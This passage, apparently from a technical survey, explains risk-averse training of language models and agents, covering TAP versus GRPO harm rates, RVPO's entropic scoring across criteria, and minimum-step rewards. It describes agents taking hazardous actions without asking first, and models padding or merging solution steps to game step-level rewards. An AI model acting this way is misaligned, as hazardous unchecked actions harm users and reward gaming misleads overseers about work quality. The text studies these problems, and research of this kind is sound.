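TAP reduced harm in every case, and task completion usually stayed within about five percentage points of GRPO's. On CAPE-Bench, the trained Qwen model asked for permission first in almost every episode. But on SafeTask, all three agents still caused harm in most hazardous episodes. For OLMo, an instruction to be careful reduced the harm rate to 80.0%, slightly below the rate with TAP. Most of these results come from a single training run.

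GRPO's poor results are partly due to the design of the tasks. Dong and colleagues set the rewards so that acting immediately was better on average, which means an agent trained to maximise the mean reward should learn to skip the check. An operator could increase the penalty for harm, but Qwen still caused harm in 94% of hazardous episodes on SafeTask when the negative rewards were multiplied by eight.

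The larger penalty had little effect because GRPO standardises rewards within each group. If one episode in a group of $n$ causes harm, its score approaches $-\sqrt{n-1}$ as the penalty grows. The comparisons did not include a risk-neutral method with a larger penalty and unstandardised rewards, so they don't show that risk aversion is the only solution.

TAP applies its risk measure to whole episodes and uses similar fixed rules to score training and testing. These rules avoid the errors of a learned reward, but they mean the tests are not an independent check for harm. The tests do measure one aspect of steadiness over repeated use. If Qwen carries out the same SafeTask request 16 times, with hazards as rare as the task specifies, the chance of at least one harmful run is 60% after TAP, compared with 81% before training and 87% after GRPO.

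### Spread between criteria

A variance penalty can also apply to a single response's scores on different criteria. A medical answer may be clearly written but incomplete, and averaging its scores lets clarity make up for incompleteness. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) penalises the spread between these scores, which is unrelated to the variation between steps that reward volatility measures.

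One method standardises the scores on each criterion across the responses to a prompt. It then combines each response's scores with the entropic formula that can also combine scores from several reward models, but averages over criteria instead of models. The parameter $k$ replaces $\theta$, so a small $k$ acts like a variance penalty and a large $k$ gives a result close to the response's lowest score. With $k = 1$, a response that scores 2 and −2 on two criteria gets about −1.33, while one that scores 0 on both gets 0, although both average 0.

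The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini judged each response against 5 to 17 criteria during training. The researchers then tested the models on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with its own criteria. The table shows average scores over five training runs of the largest model.

| How training combines the criteria | Best score during training | Score at the end |
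|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| One overall grade from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Lowest standardised score | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Entropic formula (RVPO) | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO mainly helped by reducing how much performance fell by the end of training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, an explicit variance penalty did about as well as the entropic formula. The benchmark was independent of the training judge, but it measured average quality, not the worst responses. The penalty applied to whole responses, and the experiments did not test whether a model gives the same answer each time.

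### Using the lowest step score

A learned reward model can also score each step of a solution. If the reward is the sum of these scores, a language model can earn more by adding trivial steps. Using the lowest step score as the reward removes this incentive.

| Solution | Number of steps | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps, each scoring 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Two sound steps and one wrong step scoring 0.2 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
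| The same flawed solution with five trivial steps scoring 0.9 | 8 | 6.5 | 0.2 |

Using the minimum step score also has weaknesses. Extra steps can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a model may combine several steps into one so that fewer are scored. Once a step has scored 0.2, later steps affect the minimum only if they score lower. If the reward model overrates every step of a bad solution, the minimum is also too high. The minimum also depends on how the learned reward divides a total between steps, and comparisons of whole episodes cannot determine that division.

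The reward model can also wrongly give low scores to sound steps, and these errors become more serious in long solutions. If it does this to 2% of sound steps, a correct solution with 50 steps has a 64% chance of having at least one step wrongly scored low.

Montero and colleagues tested a similar problem across criteria by randomizing the labels for one criterion. That criterion received about 2.1 times its equal share of the weight when training used only the lowest score, and 1.2 times its share with the entropic formula. Neither method noticeably affected the benchmark scores, so the test shows that training on the lowest score is more sensitive to noise, but not that the noise harmed the model.

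Applying the entropic formula to steps would reduce the effect of a single wrong score, but padding a solution would again increase its score. With $k = 10$, the flawed three-step solution in the table scores 0.31, and adding the five trivial steps raises its score to 0.41.

### What remains untested in deployed agents

None of the risk-averse training experiments above nests a risk measure over an agent's steps or penalises the variance of its step rewards. The studies with learned rewards treat each response as a single outcome, while Dong and colleagues train multi-step agents with rewards set by fixed rules. It therefore remains untested whether an agent trained on human judgements would show the compounding caution of nested measures or the pointless waiting that per-step penalties can cause.

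The models in the risk-averse experiments have at most 14 billion parameters and are much less capable than the strongest current models. The findings may differ for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which already has few mixed results on short questions. Longer tasks would be a better test because agents' results still vary more on them.

To separate the possible effects, researchers could train three versions of the same agent, one with the mean reward, one with a nested risk measure and one with a per-step penalty, and run each many times on the same tasks. People who did not label the training data could then judge the worst episodes, while the researchers separately measure how much step rewards and actions vary. Dong and colleagues also call for tests of hazards that develop over many steps and for trials with real users.
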